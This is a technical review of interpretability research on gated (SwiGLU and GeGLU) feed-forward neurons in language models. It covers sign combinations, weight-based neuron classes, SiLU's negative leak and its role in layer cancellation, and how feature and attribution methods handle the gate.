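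Developers commonly keep the ratio of depth to width fixed. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) reported that existing theory could not justify this as the best use of computation. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) has since derived a fixed best ratio from separate scaling laws for width and depth, and DeepMind's Chinchilla models have ratios close to it.

A model's shape may also matter for interpretability. Sun and colleagues start from the idea of superposition, in which a wider residual stream can hold more features with less interference. But with a fixed number of parameters, doubling the width leaves about a quarter as many layers to process those features. In their models with at least 10 million parameters, the shapes with lower loss also had outputs that were less sensitive to changes in the input. They did not count features or measure superposition inside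 the language models, so whether shapes with lower loss are also easier to interpret remains untested.

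## Reading single neurons in SwiGLU models

Researchers interpret a ReLU neuron by asking which inputs turn it on and what it then adds to the residual stream. Neither question has a single answer for a SwiGLU neuron, because it has two input vectors and can add or subtract its output vector.

### Four sign combinations

For an input x, a neuron with gate weights g, linear weights u and output vector o has the activation SiLU(g·x)·(u·x), and it adds o multiplied by this activation to the layer's output. If g·x is 2 and u·x is 3, the activation is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.3. The table compares this neuron with versions that use ReLU or GELU in the gate.

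| Gate reading | Linear reading | ReGLU | GeGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 2 | −3 | −6 | −5.9 | −5.3 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| −3 | 3 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.4 |

As the table shows, the large activations of both signs come from the human-designed gate, and the sign reversal at a closed gate comes from the activation function. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) reports that GELU's dip reaches only −0.170, compared with −0.278 for SiLU. SiLU also returns to zero much more slowly. At a gate reading of −3, GELU almost closes the gate, while SiLU still passes 14% of the linear reading with its sign reversed.

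The gate makes this leak larger than in a plain layer. An ungated SiLU neuron can subtract at most 0.28 times its output vector. In a gated neuron, the linear reading multiplies SiLU's negative output, so a linear reading of 10 can produce an activation of −2.8.

### What methods for older neurons miss

Neuroscope, a website that Neel Nanda published in 2022, lists the texts on which each neuron is most active, for many models. This works for a ReLU neuron because all its nonzero activations are positive. For a SwiGLU neuron, a list of the largest positive activations leaves out every text on which the neuron's activation is negative. Adding the largest negative activations helps, but closed-gate activations are still unlikely to appear because the dip is shallow. For the neuron in the table to reach 5.3 through a closed gate, its linear reading would have to be at least 19 in absolute value.

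Another common approach, following work by Geva and colleagues in 2021, treats each neuron as a key and a value. The key is the input vector, which matches certain contexts, and the value is the output vector, which makes certain next tokens more likely. A gated neuron has two keys, and its activation can be negative, in which case the model subtracts the value instead of adding it. For example, Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B, an open SwiGLU model, that makes the token "when" more likely if the neuron's activation is negative. The activation is negative when the residual stream doesn't yet favour "when" but does favour other words about time. If the residual stream favours neither, the activation is positive and the neuron makes "when" even less likely. A researcher who looked only at positive activations would conclude that the neuron suppresses "when".

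Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present *GLUScope*, a tool that separates the four sign combinations. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of its training data and recorded how often each combination occurred for every neuron. For each combination, the tool also shows the 16 texts with the strongest activations and the texts with the most extreme gate and linear readings.

The main example is a neuron in the last layer whose output vector points towards the token "again". Its gate was open and its linear reading negative 67.7% of the time. In these cases the neuron makes "again" less likely, often just before an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". This combination is surprising because both input vectors point away from "again" and are similar to each other, which would normally give the two readings the same sign and make the activation positive. The two combinations with a positive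 linear reading showed no obvious pattern.

The texts most clearly related to "again" came from cases where both readings are negative, which occurred 17.34% of the time. In the strongest of these, "again" was often the next word or a plausible one, as after "once". The residual stream already points somewhat towards "again" in these cases, so the gate reading is slightly below zero. SiLU maps it to a small negative number, which gives a positive activation when multiplied by the negative linear reading. The neuron therefore makes "again" more likely even though its gate reading is negative, whereas a ReGLU neuron would write nothing.

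Gerstner and Schütze point out that a tool like Neuroscope would not have shown these texts. They based their interpretation on the weights and the example texts and did not test how the model's predictions change without the closed-gate activations. The interpretation also concerns only one neuron, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

### Six classes of neuron

Researchers can also learn something about what a gated neuron does from its weights alone. In a 2025 study, Gerstner and Schütze classified every feed-forward neuron in 12 models by the directions of its three weight vectors. Ten of the models use SwiGLU, and the two Gemma 2 models use GeGLU. They compared the vectors by cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Flipping the signs of both u and o leaves the neuron unchanged, so only the size of the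 cosine between g and o matters. They counted a cosine as different from zero if its size was above 0.5.

| Class | Cosine of u and o | Cosine of g and o | Effect while the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Positive | Large | Adds more of the direction that opened the gate |
| Depletion | Negative | Large | Removes some of that direction |
| Conditional enrichment | Positive | Near zero | Strengthens the linear reading's direction, whichever sign it has |
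| Conditional depletion | Negative | Near zero | Weakens the linear reading's direction, whichever sign it has |
| Proportional change | Near zero | Large | Changes the gate's direction by an amount set by the linear reading |
| Orthogonal output | Near zero | Near zero | Writes a direction unlike either input vector |

Suppose that u and o both point towards the token "review", and that g responds when the model predicts a verb. This is a conditional enrichment neuron. When the model predicts a verb, the neuron makes "review" more likely if it is already likely, and pushes the residual stream further away from "review" if the stream already points away from it.

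In Llama-3.2-3B, which Gerstner and Schütze consider typical, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction that they also read. In layers 7 to 11, about half did. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Proportional change and depletion became more common in the last few layers. In all 12 models, the median cosine between u and o was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that earlier layers add information related to what the model has read, for example about a named place, and that later layers remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. They had not yet tested this by removing neurons.

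The other three quarters of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B count as orthogonal output, but membership in this class depends heavily on the threshold. Two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a neuron with a cosine of 0.3 is far from random but still falls into this class. Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster around zero, and many neurons in this class belonged to clusters with a clearly positive or negative cosine between u and o.

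Case studies showed that g and u often respond to the same concept, even though they were close to perpendicular in most neurons. Gerstner and Schütze call this pattern double checking. For example, g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), so both respond to a concept in that direction. If both input vectors were (1, 0), the gate would be open for half of all directions, and the activation would be positive throughout that half. With g and u perpendicular, both readings are positive for only a quarter of all directions, so the neuron can pick out a concept more precisely. One conditional enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B double-checks for "well", and its strongest activation came at the "Oh" in "Oh, well".

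The gate gives researchers a second input vector to examine, but it can also help them interpret a neuron. In double checking, both input vectors respond to the same concept, so researchers have two chances to identify it. It is unclear how common this is. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons in the last layers whose output vectors clearly favoured particular tokens, and they acknowledge that readers could accuse them of cherry-picking.

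Gerstner and Schütze also compared their results with earlier findings on models without gates. In GPT-2, which uses GELU, depletion neurons appear mostly in earlier layers instead of later ones. In OPT, which uses ReLU, some early neurons respond to a token and then suppress it. They conclude that gated models have quite a different internal structure. This difference is a good reason to check findings from GPT-2 before applying them to gated models, but the gate may not cause it, because the models also differ in size, training data and other parts of their design.

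### When the gate is usually closed

A follow-up, *Weakening neurons* (Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, 2026), sorts neurons into strengthening and weakening ones by the same cosine between u and o. Its subtitle attributes "outsize influence" to weakening neurons, but a cosine alone can't establish influence because it doesn't measure how often or how strongly a neuron is active. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) compares each neuron's cosine with those of mismatched pairs of vectors to check that the alignment isn't just a property of the layer as a whole.

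It also can't show that a neuron weakens anything on a given token. Suppose u and o are the same vector, so the neuron counts as strengthening. If the linear reading is 3 and the gate reading is 2, the neuron adds 5.3 times that vector. If the gate reading is −1 instead, it subtracts 0.8 times the vector and so weakens what it read. A neuron that counts as weakening likewise strengthens what it read when its gate reading is negative.

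Oh and colleagues therefore measured how a neuron's input relates to its output on running text. They call the neuron's output vector its writer, and they define its reader as the direction in which a small change to the layer's input raises the activation fastest, averaged over many tokens. If the dot product of reader and writer is negative, the neuron's output opposes the input direction that activates it. Most of their results come from ungated GELU models they trained themselves, with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters and three runs at each size.

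In the 405-million-parameter models, half the neurons pushed back before training and 83.2% did afterwards. Among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, the share after training was 98.5%. To check that training had matched particular readers with particular writers, the team shuffled the writers within each layer 999 times. They scored each version by the symmetry of the layer's response to small changes in its input, and every trained model scored higher than all its shuffled versions. They also shuffled the writers partway through training and let training continue. The writers turned towards their new readers, while the readers barely moved. After the earliest three of these four shuffles, the loss recovered fully, even though the writers came only about halfway back to the undisturbed arrangement (a cosine of one half). Training therefore builds these pairs, but more than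 one arrangement works equally well.

These results also show limits to the key-value approach in models without a gate. Only about one neuron in twelve changed next-token scores by more than the team's threshold, and most of those were in the last quarter of the network. In seven of every ten neurons, the output vector opposed the neuron's own input weights and acted mainly on neurons in later layers. The tokens favoured by the output vector therefore reveal little about what most neurons do, and SwiGLU is not the cause of this limitation.

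At first sight, Oh and colleagues' results conflict with the many enrichment neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found in gated models. Part of the explanation may be the closed gate. Leaving normalisation aside, the reader of a gated neuron with activation function φ is

φ(g·x)·u + φ′(g·x)·(u·x)·g

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Take a conditional enrichment neuron with o = u, both of length 1 and perpendicular to g. The second term then drops out of the dot product with o, which leaves φ(g·x). This is 1.76 at a gate reading of 2 and −0.27 at a gate reading of −1. The same neuron therefore strengthens what it reads when its gate is open and pushes back when its gate is closed, and the average depends on how often each happens.

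Gerstner and Schütze report a strong negative correlation in OLMo-7B between how closely a neuron's u and o align and how often its gate is open. Many neurons that look like enrichment neurons by their weights could therefore weakly oppose what they read on most tokens. Oh and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in the gated model OLMo-1B, where the weights of the first layers suggested amplification but the layers' actual response to a small change went the other way. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trace a cancellation between neighbouring layers to the same leak. With a ReLU gate, a neuron would write nothing while its gate was closed, so a class based on its weights would never have the wrong sign.

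### Negative gate readings and grammar

The leak could still be harmless if models didn't use it. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do by removing the leak from a few neurons. The experiments covered three SwiGLU models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B) and Pythia, a family of ungated GELU models.

Kong and colleagues first looked for neurons with unusual inputs to the activation function, which in the SwiGLU models are the gate readings. For most neurons, these values roughly follow a normal distribution over many tokens. They ranked neurons by their Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution, which measures how far the values would have to move to fit it. The top-ranked neurons departed from a normal distribution mostly below zero. Kong and colleagues then replaced every negative input to these neurons' activation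 functions with zero. In a SwiGLU model, this stops the leak and leaves the neuron unchanged when its gate is open.

Doing this to the top 2% of neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, while doubling Qwen's took the top 5%. Altering randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect. Raising perplexity as much as the top 1% did required altering roughly 50% of the lowest-ranked neurons in Mistral, 35% in Llama and 20% in Qwen.

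Kong and colleagues used this second group as a control, because a badly damaged model does worse at most things. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in one detail, and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Altering the top 1% of neurons greatly lowered accuracy on these pairs, more in Llama and Mistral than in Qwen, while altering the control group hardly affected it. On eight other benchmarks, covering science questions, common sense and reading, altering the control group generally did more damage. It raised Llama's average error by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the top 1%. TruthfulQA was the only benchmark of the eight on which altering the top 1% had the larger effect.

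The harm was greatest in early layers. Altering the top neurons in just the first four layers of Llama raised the error by 20% on sentences with words such as "ever", which are grammatical only in certain contexts. Compared with the control, the altered model was worse mainly at predicting determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, with no such difference for nouns and ordinary verbs.

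A neuron in Pythia 1.4B shows how inputs below zero can carry information. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of tokens with similar input vectors that this neuron mapped far apart, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both values were negative. GELU maps −1 to −0.16 and −5 to almost exactly zero, so the difference can still affect later layers, whereas ReLU would map both to zero.

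This is the strongest evidence that interpretability researchers can't treat SiLU as a smoother ReLU, because it comes from changing the models and includes a control that did the same overall damage. It shows that trained models use the negative side, but not that models need it to learn grammar, since ReLU models learn grammar too. Kong and colleagues note that ReLU models must do so by another mechanism. Ge and colleagues had found something similar on the positive side, where trained SwiGLU models depended on large gate values that models trained with a bounded gate didn't need.

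Pythia has neither a gate nor SiLU, yet its neurons use negative inputs in the same way. The difficulty therefore comes from smooth activation functions with a dip, and it would have arisen even if developers had kept GELU.

### Why studies of the gate came late

Shazeer introduced SwiGLU in February 2020. PaLM used it by 2022 and LLaMA by 2023, and in May 2024 *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* called it the most widely used gated layer in recent language models. In May 2025, Gerstner and Schütze published what appears to be the earliest broad study of individual neurons that explicitly deals with the gate. This was about five years after Shazeer's paper, but only about two after LLaMA. Kong and colleagues followed in September 2025. Gerstner and Schütze released GLUScope in February 2026 and described it as the first tool to take the four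 sign combinations into account.

The shorter figure is fairer because Google did not release PaLM's weights, and outside researchers can't inspect a model's neurons without them. Even after LLaMA, older models had practical advantages. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compares neurons across copies of GPT-2 trained from five different random seeds, with some additional experiments on Pythia. All the models in the study use GELU. This kind of comparison needs several training runs of the same model, and these copies of GPT-2 already existed. Kong and colleagues chose Pythia for their work on training because its developers had published checkpoints from throughout training. Gerstner and Schütze chose OLMo because its training data are public, unlike those of most open-weight models.

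Many researchers had also turned away from single neurons because, if superposition is widespread, a neuron is the wrong unit to study, with or without a gate. From 2022 this view led to a series of papers on sparse autoencoders, but later studies found that autoencoders don't always outperform simpler methods, so the question is still open. Neurons have an advantage over learned features in that their input weights are exact, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) gives an example of how this helps. In a GELU model, a change at layer 8 along the input weights of one layer-10 neuron moved the token "around" from rank 1,116 to rank 32 among the possible next tokens. With that neuron removed, the same change moved it only from 981 to 869. Across twelve neurons, an average of 86% of the effect passed through the target neuron when the direction came from the weights, compared with 55% when it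 came from an estimate based on activations. A similar experiment in a SwiGLU model would have to deal with two sets of input weights and control the sign of their product.

Researchers already neglected the negative side before SwiGLU spread in open models, so the availability of models doesn't explain the neglect. GPT-2 had been open since 2019, and its GELU neurons also produce negative outputs. Gerstner and Schütze quote a 2023 paper that described GELU as "essentially the same activation as a ReLU", though its writers also said they would welcome examples in which the negative values mattered. Kong and colleagues likewise call the focus on large positive activations a carry-over from ReLU. The neglect extended to the search-found curve, whose deeper and wider dip made the problem somewhat worse.

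The 2024 paper on sparsity, which is about making models smaller, handled all three weight matrices of a gated layer a year before the first broad neuron study did, so the mathematics of the gate was not the obstacle either. Once interpretability researchers turned to gated neurons, the main changes were simple. They had to record both readings with their signs and check whether the gate was open before interpreting a neuron's output.

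## How SiLU's negative side affected a reading of layer cancellation

A closed SiLU gate outputs a slightly negative value instead of zero, which reverses the sign of what the neuron writes. Across thousands of neurons, this leak also changes how transformer blocks respond to one another. Researchers had interpreted that response as a judgement about content.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that the vectors neighbouring blocks add to the residual stream (their writes) partly cancel. The "layers" in the title are whole blocks, each with its attention and feed-forward layers. Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine between the writes of adjacent blocks was about −0.2 in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). At that cosine, if the two writes are equally long, the second removes a fifth of the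 first. Random vectors of the same size (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B) typically have a cosine within 0.02 of zero. The writes of blocks further apart did not oppose each other on average, and GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the pattern.

### The propose-and-reject hypothesis

Patrawala and colleagues suggested that a block writes several candidate features and that the next block, whose attention layer gathers more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one block might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. If this is right, some of the features that researchers find in a block's output are removed by the next block. That could explain why labels for sparse autoencoder features often fit the text poorly, and why steering a model requires adding so much of a feature's direction to the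 residual stream.

Several findings fit the hypothesis. In OLMo 7B, the opposition was absent after 5% of training and began to appear after 21%, so the model learns it. It was also more common on tokens that depend on context, such as numbers and punctuation. In text written by Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averaged 12.4 pairs of adjacent blocks with a cosine below −0.1, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". When the team doubled a block's write, the next block opposed it more strongly, which shows that the second block responds to the first.

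The evidence that the response is selective came from the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a block's write changes when its input changes slightly. The team made this matrix symmetric and computed its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of −1 means the block cancels a small push in the corresponding direction, and a positive one means it amplifies the push. For the fifty directions in which the previous write was strongest, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5, whereas a block that shrank everything equally would produce only one cluster.

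Patrawala and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not explicitly test" the hypothesis. Most of their findings, apart from the two clusters, would look much the same if each block counteracted almost anything in its input.

### Measuring the damping

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this alternative in ten gated models. They removed the previous block's write v from the next block's input, inserted another vector u of the same length, and ran the next block again. Let x₀ be the input without v, and c(x) what the next block writes when its input is x. The damping of u is

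D(u) = û·[c(x₀) − c(x₀ + u)] / ‖u‖

where ‖u‖ is the length of u and û is u scaled to length one. In words, this is how much less the block writes along u because u is in its input, as a fraction of u.

The next block also writes an amount C along v when v is absent, again measured as a fraction of v. When v is present, the block writes C − D(v) along it, so it cancels part of v only if the damping D(v) is larger than C. In Llama-3.2-1B, C is 0.257 and D(v) is 0.502, so the block writes −0.245 along v, which removes about a quarter of it.

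This also explains an odd result in the earlier paper. When Patrawala and colleagues removed a block's write, v, from the next block's input, the next block sometimes wrote in the direction of v, which looked like compensation. With v removed, there is nothing to damp, so only the positive C remains.

If the next block's damping depends on content, it should damp the real write much more than a vector without that content. Dam and Gopalakrishnan replaced the real write with either a random direction or a random draw with the same covariance as the previous block's writes. The covariance-matched draw lies in the directions the previous block usually writes to, but carries no particular token's content. They left out each block's average write and the five coordinates largest across tokens, because these can dominate the cosines. The last two columns of the table give the share of the cancellation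 that would remain if the block damped the real write only as much as the substitute.

| Model | C | Damping | Net | Random direction | Random draw from previous block's writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.257 | 0.502 | −0.245 | 70% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.204 | 0.393 | −0.189 | 57% | 95% |
| OLMo-1B | 0.183 | 0.355 | −0.172 | 59% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.218 | 0.364 | −0.146 | 55% | 88% |
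| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.152 | 0.289 | −0.137 | 69% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.156 | 0.287 | −0.131 | 59% | 91% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.126 | 0.169 | −0.043 | 40% | 143% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.128 | 0.168 | −0.040 | 47% | 136% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.162 | 0.201 | −0.039 | 50% | 155% |

In nine of the ten models, damping that any random direction would receive accounts for 40% to 70% of the cancellation. The tenth, TinyLlama-1.1B, had no cancellation. In the six models with clear cancellation, the damping of random draws from the previous block's writes accounts for 88% to 102%, so at most 12% could depend on the particular token's write. A figure above 100% means the block damped the random draws more than the real write.

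When the average writes and the large coordinates were left in, as in the earlier paper, the result for random directions held in five of the six models that showed clear cancellation, and the result for random draws held in four of them.

Directions that the previous block often uses are damped more than random directions, which could be a kind of fixed rejection that applies in every context. If the damping instead depended on how well each write fitted the context, it would be stronger for writes that fitted badly. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared the quarter of contexts with the most surprising next token with the quarter with the least surprising one. The extra damping hardly differed between them in five of the six models. In the sixth, OLMo-1B, the difference was a tenth of the cancellation.

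### Harmful and helpful parts

The feed-forward part of a write is a sum of contributions from single neurons, each of which makes the model's prediction slightly better or worse. In a second test, Dam and Gopalakrishnan estimated these effects from the gradient of the loss and labelled each contribution helpful or harmful. To check the labels, they replaced the 2% most harmful contributions with their averages, which lowered the loss. Doing the same to the 2% most helpful ones raised it.

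If the next block filters out mistakes, it should damp harmful contributions more than helpful ones. In seven models, its feed-forward layer damped harmful contributions at 0.98 to 1.02 times the rate of helpful ones.

An insensitive test could also produce this result, so the researchers added an artificial mechanism that removed a quarter of each of the 64 strongest harmful contributions. The test detected it in every model. By the same measure, OLMo-1B could be removing at most 6.4% of a harmful contribution, and the other six models at most 0.6%. The researchers also ran the whole block, including attention, in two models and got the same result.

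Dam and Gopalakrishnan also repeated the eigenvalue analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the write from a different token of the same document. Two clusters appeared again, so their presence does not show that the block responds to the current token's content. However, the upper cluster held only 16% of the eigenvalues, compared with 29% for the token's own write. The damping account does not explain this difference.

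In three models, the next block was somewhat selective. It damped directions 1.04 to 1.14 times as much when their tokens didn't fit the context as when they did. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found that models resist small pushes, but less along candidate feature directions than along mixtures of two such directions. That selectivity depends on whether a direction represents a feature, not on whether the feature fits the text.

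### How closed gates cause damping

In the models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, 62% to 83% of gates are closed at a given token. In most neurons, the output vector o points at least slightly in the direction of the linear input weights u. When its gate is closed, such a neuron writes back a small negative copy of what it reads.

One neuron shrinks what it reads only along its own input direction, but thousands of them together shrink, on average, the directions that the layer reads, without any judgement about content. In all ten gated models, closed neurons of this kind produced 71% to 140% of the feed-forward layer's damping of the previous write. The share can exceed 100% because similar neurons with open gates amplify what they read.

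The mismatch between weights and behaviour that Oh and colleagues found in OLMo-1B is extreme in the first block. Judging by the weights alone, about 0.5% of neurons there oppose what they read, but when the model processes text, about 99.5% do. Their results suggest that SiLU's negative outputs aren't the only cause. When they set the negative gate outputs to zero, opposition fell mostly in the first blocks, and most neurons in the middle blocks still opposed what they read.

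Gemma-2B also shows clear cancellation, and its gates use GELU, which was designed by hand. The damping therefore comes from a property that GELU shares with SiLU, which was found by automated search.

### Removing the leak

Dam and Gopalakrishnan then set the gate's output to zero whenever the gate was closed. They did this in one feed-forward layer at a time, gradually during further training, and from the start of training. The table gives the damping of the feed-forward layer alone and the cosine between the writes of adjacent blocks.

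| Experiment | Model | Damping, with leak → without | Cosine, with leak → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.336 → −0.010 | −0.184 → −0.029 |
| One layer at a time | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.497 → −0.032 | −0.222 → +0.032 |
| Further training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.320 → −0.002 | −0.170 → +0.021 |
| Further training | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.438 → −0.079 | −0.181 → +0.148 |
| From scratch | 60 million parameters | 0.119 to 0.134 → 0.023 to 0.048 | −0.031 to −0.026 → −0.022 to +0.038 |

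The one-layer experiment adds little to the neuron count above, since it removes the same contributions. As a control, the researchers switched off randomly chosen open neurons, and the cancellation became stronger. Under a rule set in advance, the experiment failed to show that the effect was specific to closed gates, because the control also changed the cosine substantially, though in the opposite direction.

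Further training is more informative because it gave the other neurons a chance to rebuild the damping. They did not do so over 249 million tokens, or over another 118 million in the one run that continued. The change made the models worse, by 0.165 nats per token in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.341 in Llama-3.2-1B. General damage could have weakened the cancellation, so Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained two more versions of Qwen that kept the leak but lost about as much accuracy. One dropped open neurons at random, and the other capped their gate outputs. Both still cancelled, with cosines of −0.175 and −0.218, which is good evidence that the leak maintains the cancellation in that model. Llama had only one run, and its control did not match the loss closely enough.

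Models trained from scratch without the leak from SiLU's negative side needed 8.7 billion tokens to reach the loss that ordinary models reached after 5.7 billion. The models without the leak recovered part of the damping through open neurons, and one of the four still showed layer cancellation.

### Where the evidence is weaker

Before running the substitution test, Dam and Gopalakrishnan wrote down what would refute their claim that the cancellation is mostly not specific to the write. One condition was that, in three of the four models that cancel only weakly, more than half of the cancellation disappeared when the block damped its write only as much as it damped a random direction or draws from a dissimilar block's writes. This happened in Llama-2-7B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B.

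The weak models seem to fail because their damping exceeds C by so little. Llama-2-7B damps its real write 1.18 times as much as a random direction, almost the same ratio as Llama-3.2-1B (1.17), but its damping exceeds C by only 0.043. If it damped the real write at the random direction's rate, the damping would fall from 0.169 to 0.143, and the net would be −0.017, or 40% of the original. Most of the damping is therefore generic in all nine models, but the claim that most of the cancellation is generic fails in the weak ones by the researchers' own standard. Even in those models, the blocks damped random draws from the previous block's writes more than the real write, so the failure doesn't support propose-and-reject.

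The evidence from training from scratch comes from one small configuration. With two other training recipes, the ordinary models showed no cancellation to remove. A comparison of two 1.3-billion-parameter models released by Zhang and colleagues suggests the opposite effect. Neither model cancels, but the ReGLU model, which has no leak, has the lower cosine (0.021 against 0.047 for SwiGLU).

Models without gates also damp. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, the damping comes from active neurons whose output vectors oppose their input weights. It reached 0.361 in Pythia-160m, more than in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In OLMo-1B, it came from similar open neurons early in training and from closed gates later. Training seems to favour damping in many designs, and a smooth gate makes it easy to produce.

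Damping may be useful because it limits the growth of errors. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits and followed the error through the model's 64 blocks. Each block's new error tended to oppose the error it inherited. Over the first 48 blocks, this opposition offset half of the growth in squared error that the new errors would otherwise have caused. In a randomly initialised model, the effect was close to zero. When the team removed the opposing part in blocks 17 to 48, the final relative error nearly tripled. Because a rounding error is not a candidate feature, this is separate evidence that blocks dampen what they receive regardless of its content, although Chen and colleagues did not examine the gates.

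Generic damping could also mislead researchers who delete a component to see what it does. After the deletion, later components often seem to compensate for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that at least some of this apparent self-repair occurs because the deletion removes opposition that was already active in the intact model.

Two further tests did not rule out the earlier interpretation. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan added back what a feed-forward layer had erased from the previous write, the loss rose 1.3 to 3.5 times as much as it did after an unrelated push of the same size. The layer may have removed something wrong, or later blocks may simply have adapted to its absence. Steering took a smaller push in the Qwen model trained without the leak than in the ordinary one, as expected if Patrawala and colleagues' explanation is right. But the version with capped gates, which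 kept the leak, needed almost as small a push, so removing the leak was probably not the reason.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan's preprint is dated 1 December 2026, and Patrawala and colleagues have not yet published a reply. For now, opposition between blocks is poor evidence that a model has discarded a feature. The same caution applies to methods that follow features across blocks, such as transcoders.

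## Feature, circuit and attribution methods on SwiGLU models

Researchers who study single SwiGLU neurons have to track two readings and their signs, but some other interpretability methods don't use those readings. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders work on gated models unchanged, but methods that trace credit backwards through a layer needed a new rule because the path runs through the gate's multiplication.

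### Methods that bypass the gate

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from the model, such as the residual stream or a layer's output, and computes a list of features f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The model's activation function doesn't appear in either formula. The ReLU belongs to the autoencoder, and some researchers replace it with a threshold or keep only the K largest features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses autoencoders of this kind on GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, which have no gates, and on two Gemma 2 models, which have GELU gates. The Gemma autoencoders come from a public collection, Gemma Scope. A similar collection, Llama Scope, covers Llama 3.1 8B, a SwiGLU model. Its smaller autoencoders have 32,768 features, eight for each of the 4,096 numbers in the vector.

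The activation function can still affect the vectors that an autoencoder takes as input. For example, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trace damping to closed gates, and this damping changes how much of one block's output remains after the next block.

Reconstructions are also imperfect, in both gated and ungated models. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained five autoencoders on the output of one feed-forward layer in a gated model of 335 million parameters. The longest-trained one had a normalised squared error of 0.15 and recovered 66% of the loss, so about a third of the layer's contribution to prediction was missing. Circuit studies often add the reconstruction error as a separate node, which nobody can interpret. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found that removing the error nodes for the residual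 stream severely disrupted Pythia-70M, while removing those for the attention and feed-forward layers did less damage.

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input without modeling the steps in between. This makes it easy to apply to SwiGLU but leaves the layer's own computation unexplained. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) describes transcoders as circumventing the feed-forward layer and raises the question of how they behave on inputs unlike their training data.

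The gate makes this question more pressing. Suppose a neuron multiplies two readings, a and b, and each is either 0 or 1 in the training text. A transcoder feature max(a + b − 1, 0) then matches the product, since both equal 1 when a = b = 1 and 0 otherwise. If both readings are 3 in a new text, the neuron gives 9 and the feature gives 5. If both are −1, the neuron gives 1 and the feature gives 0. More features could reduce the error, but only where it appears in the training data.

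### Splitting credit across a product

Researchers can use activation patching to find out which components matter for a behaviour. They run the model on a prompt, replace one component's activity with its activity on an altered prompt, and measure how much the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects of all components. It multiplies each component's change in activity by the gradient of the answer. The gradient describes only small changes, so the estimate can be badly wrong for large ones.

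Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods, starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. The rules are designed so that the shares in every layer add up to the score. An early version for transformers left out the feed-forward layers, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out, so the choice of activation function made no difference to it. Versions that include these layers need a rule for the activation function and, in a gated model, another for multiplying the gate by the other branch.

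For the product of 3 and 2, multiplying each input by its gradient gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the first input and 2 × 3 = 6 for the second. These attributions add up to 12, twice the output of 6.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive a rule that removes the double counting. When N inputs are multiplied together, each receives 1/N of the credit, so in 3 × 2 = 6 each input gets 3. They derive the rule in two ways. The first uses Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be switched on. Starting from zero, the 3 adds nothing if it is switched on first, because the other input is still zero, and adds 6 if it is switched on second. Its average is 3, and the same is true of the 2. The second derivation approximates the product ab near a = 3 and b = 2 by the linear function 2a + 3b − 6. The terms 2a and 3b each equal 6, and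 sharing the constant −6 equally reduces each credit to 3.

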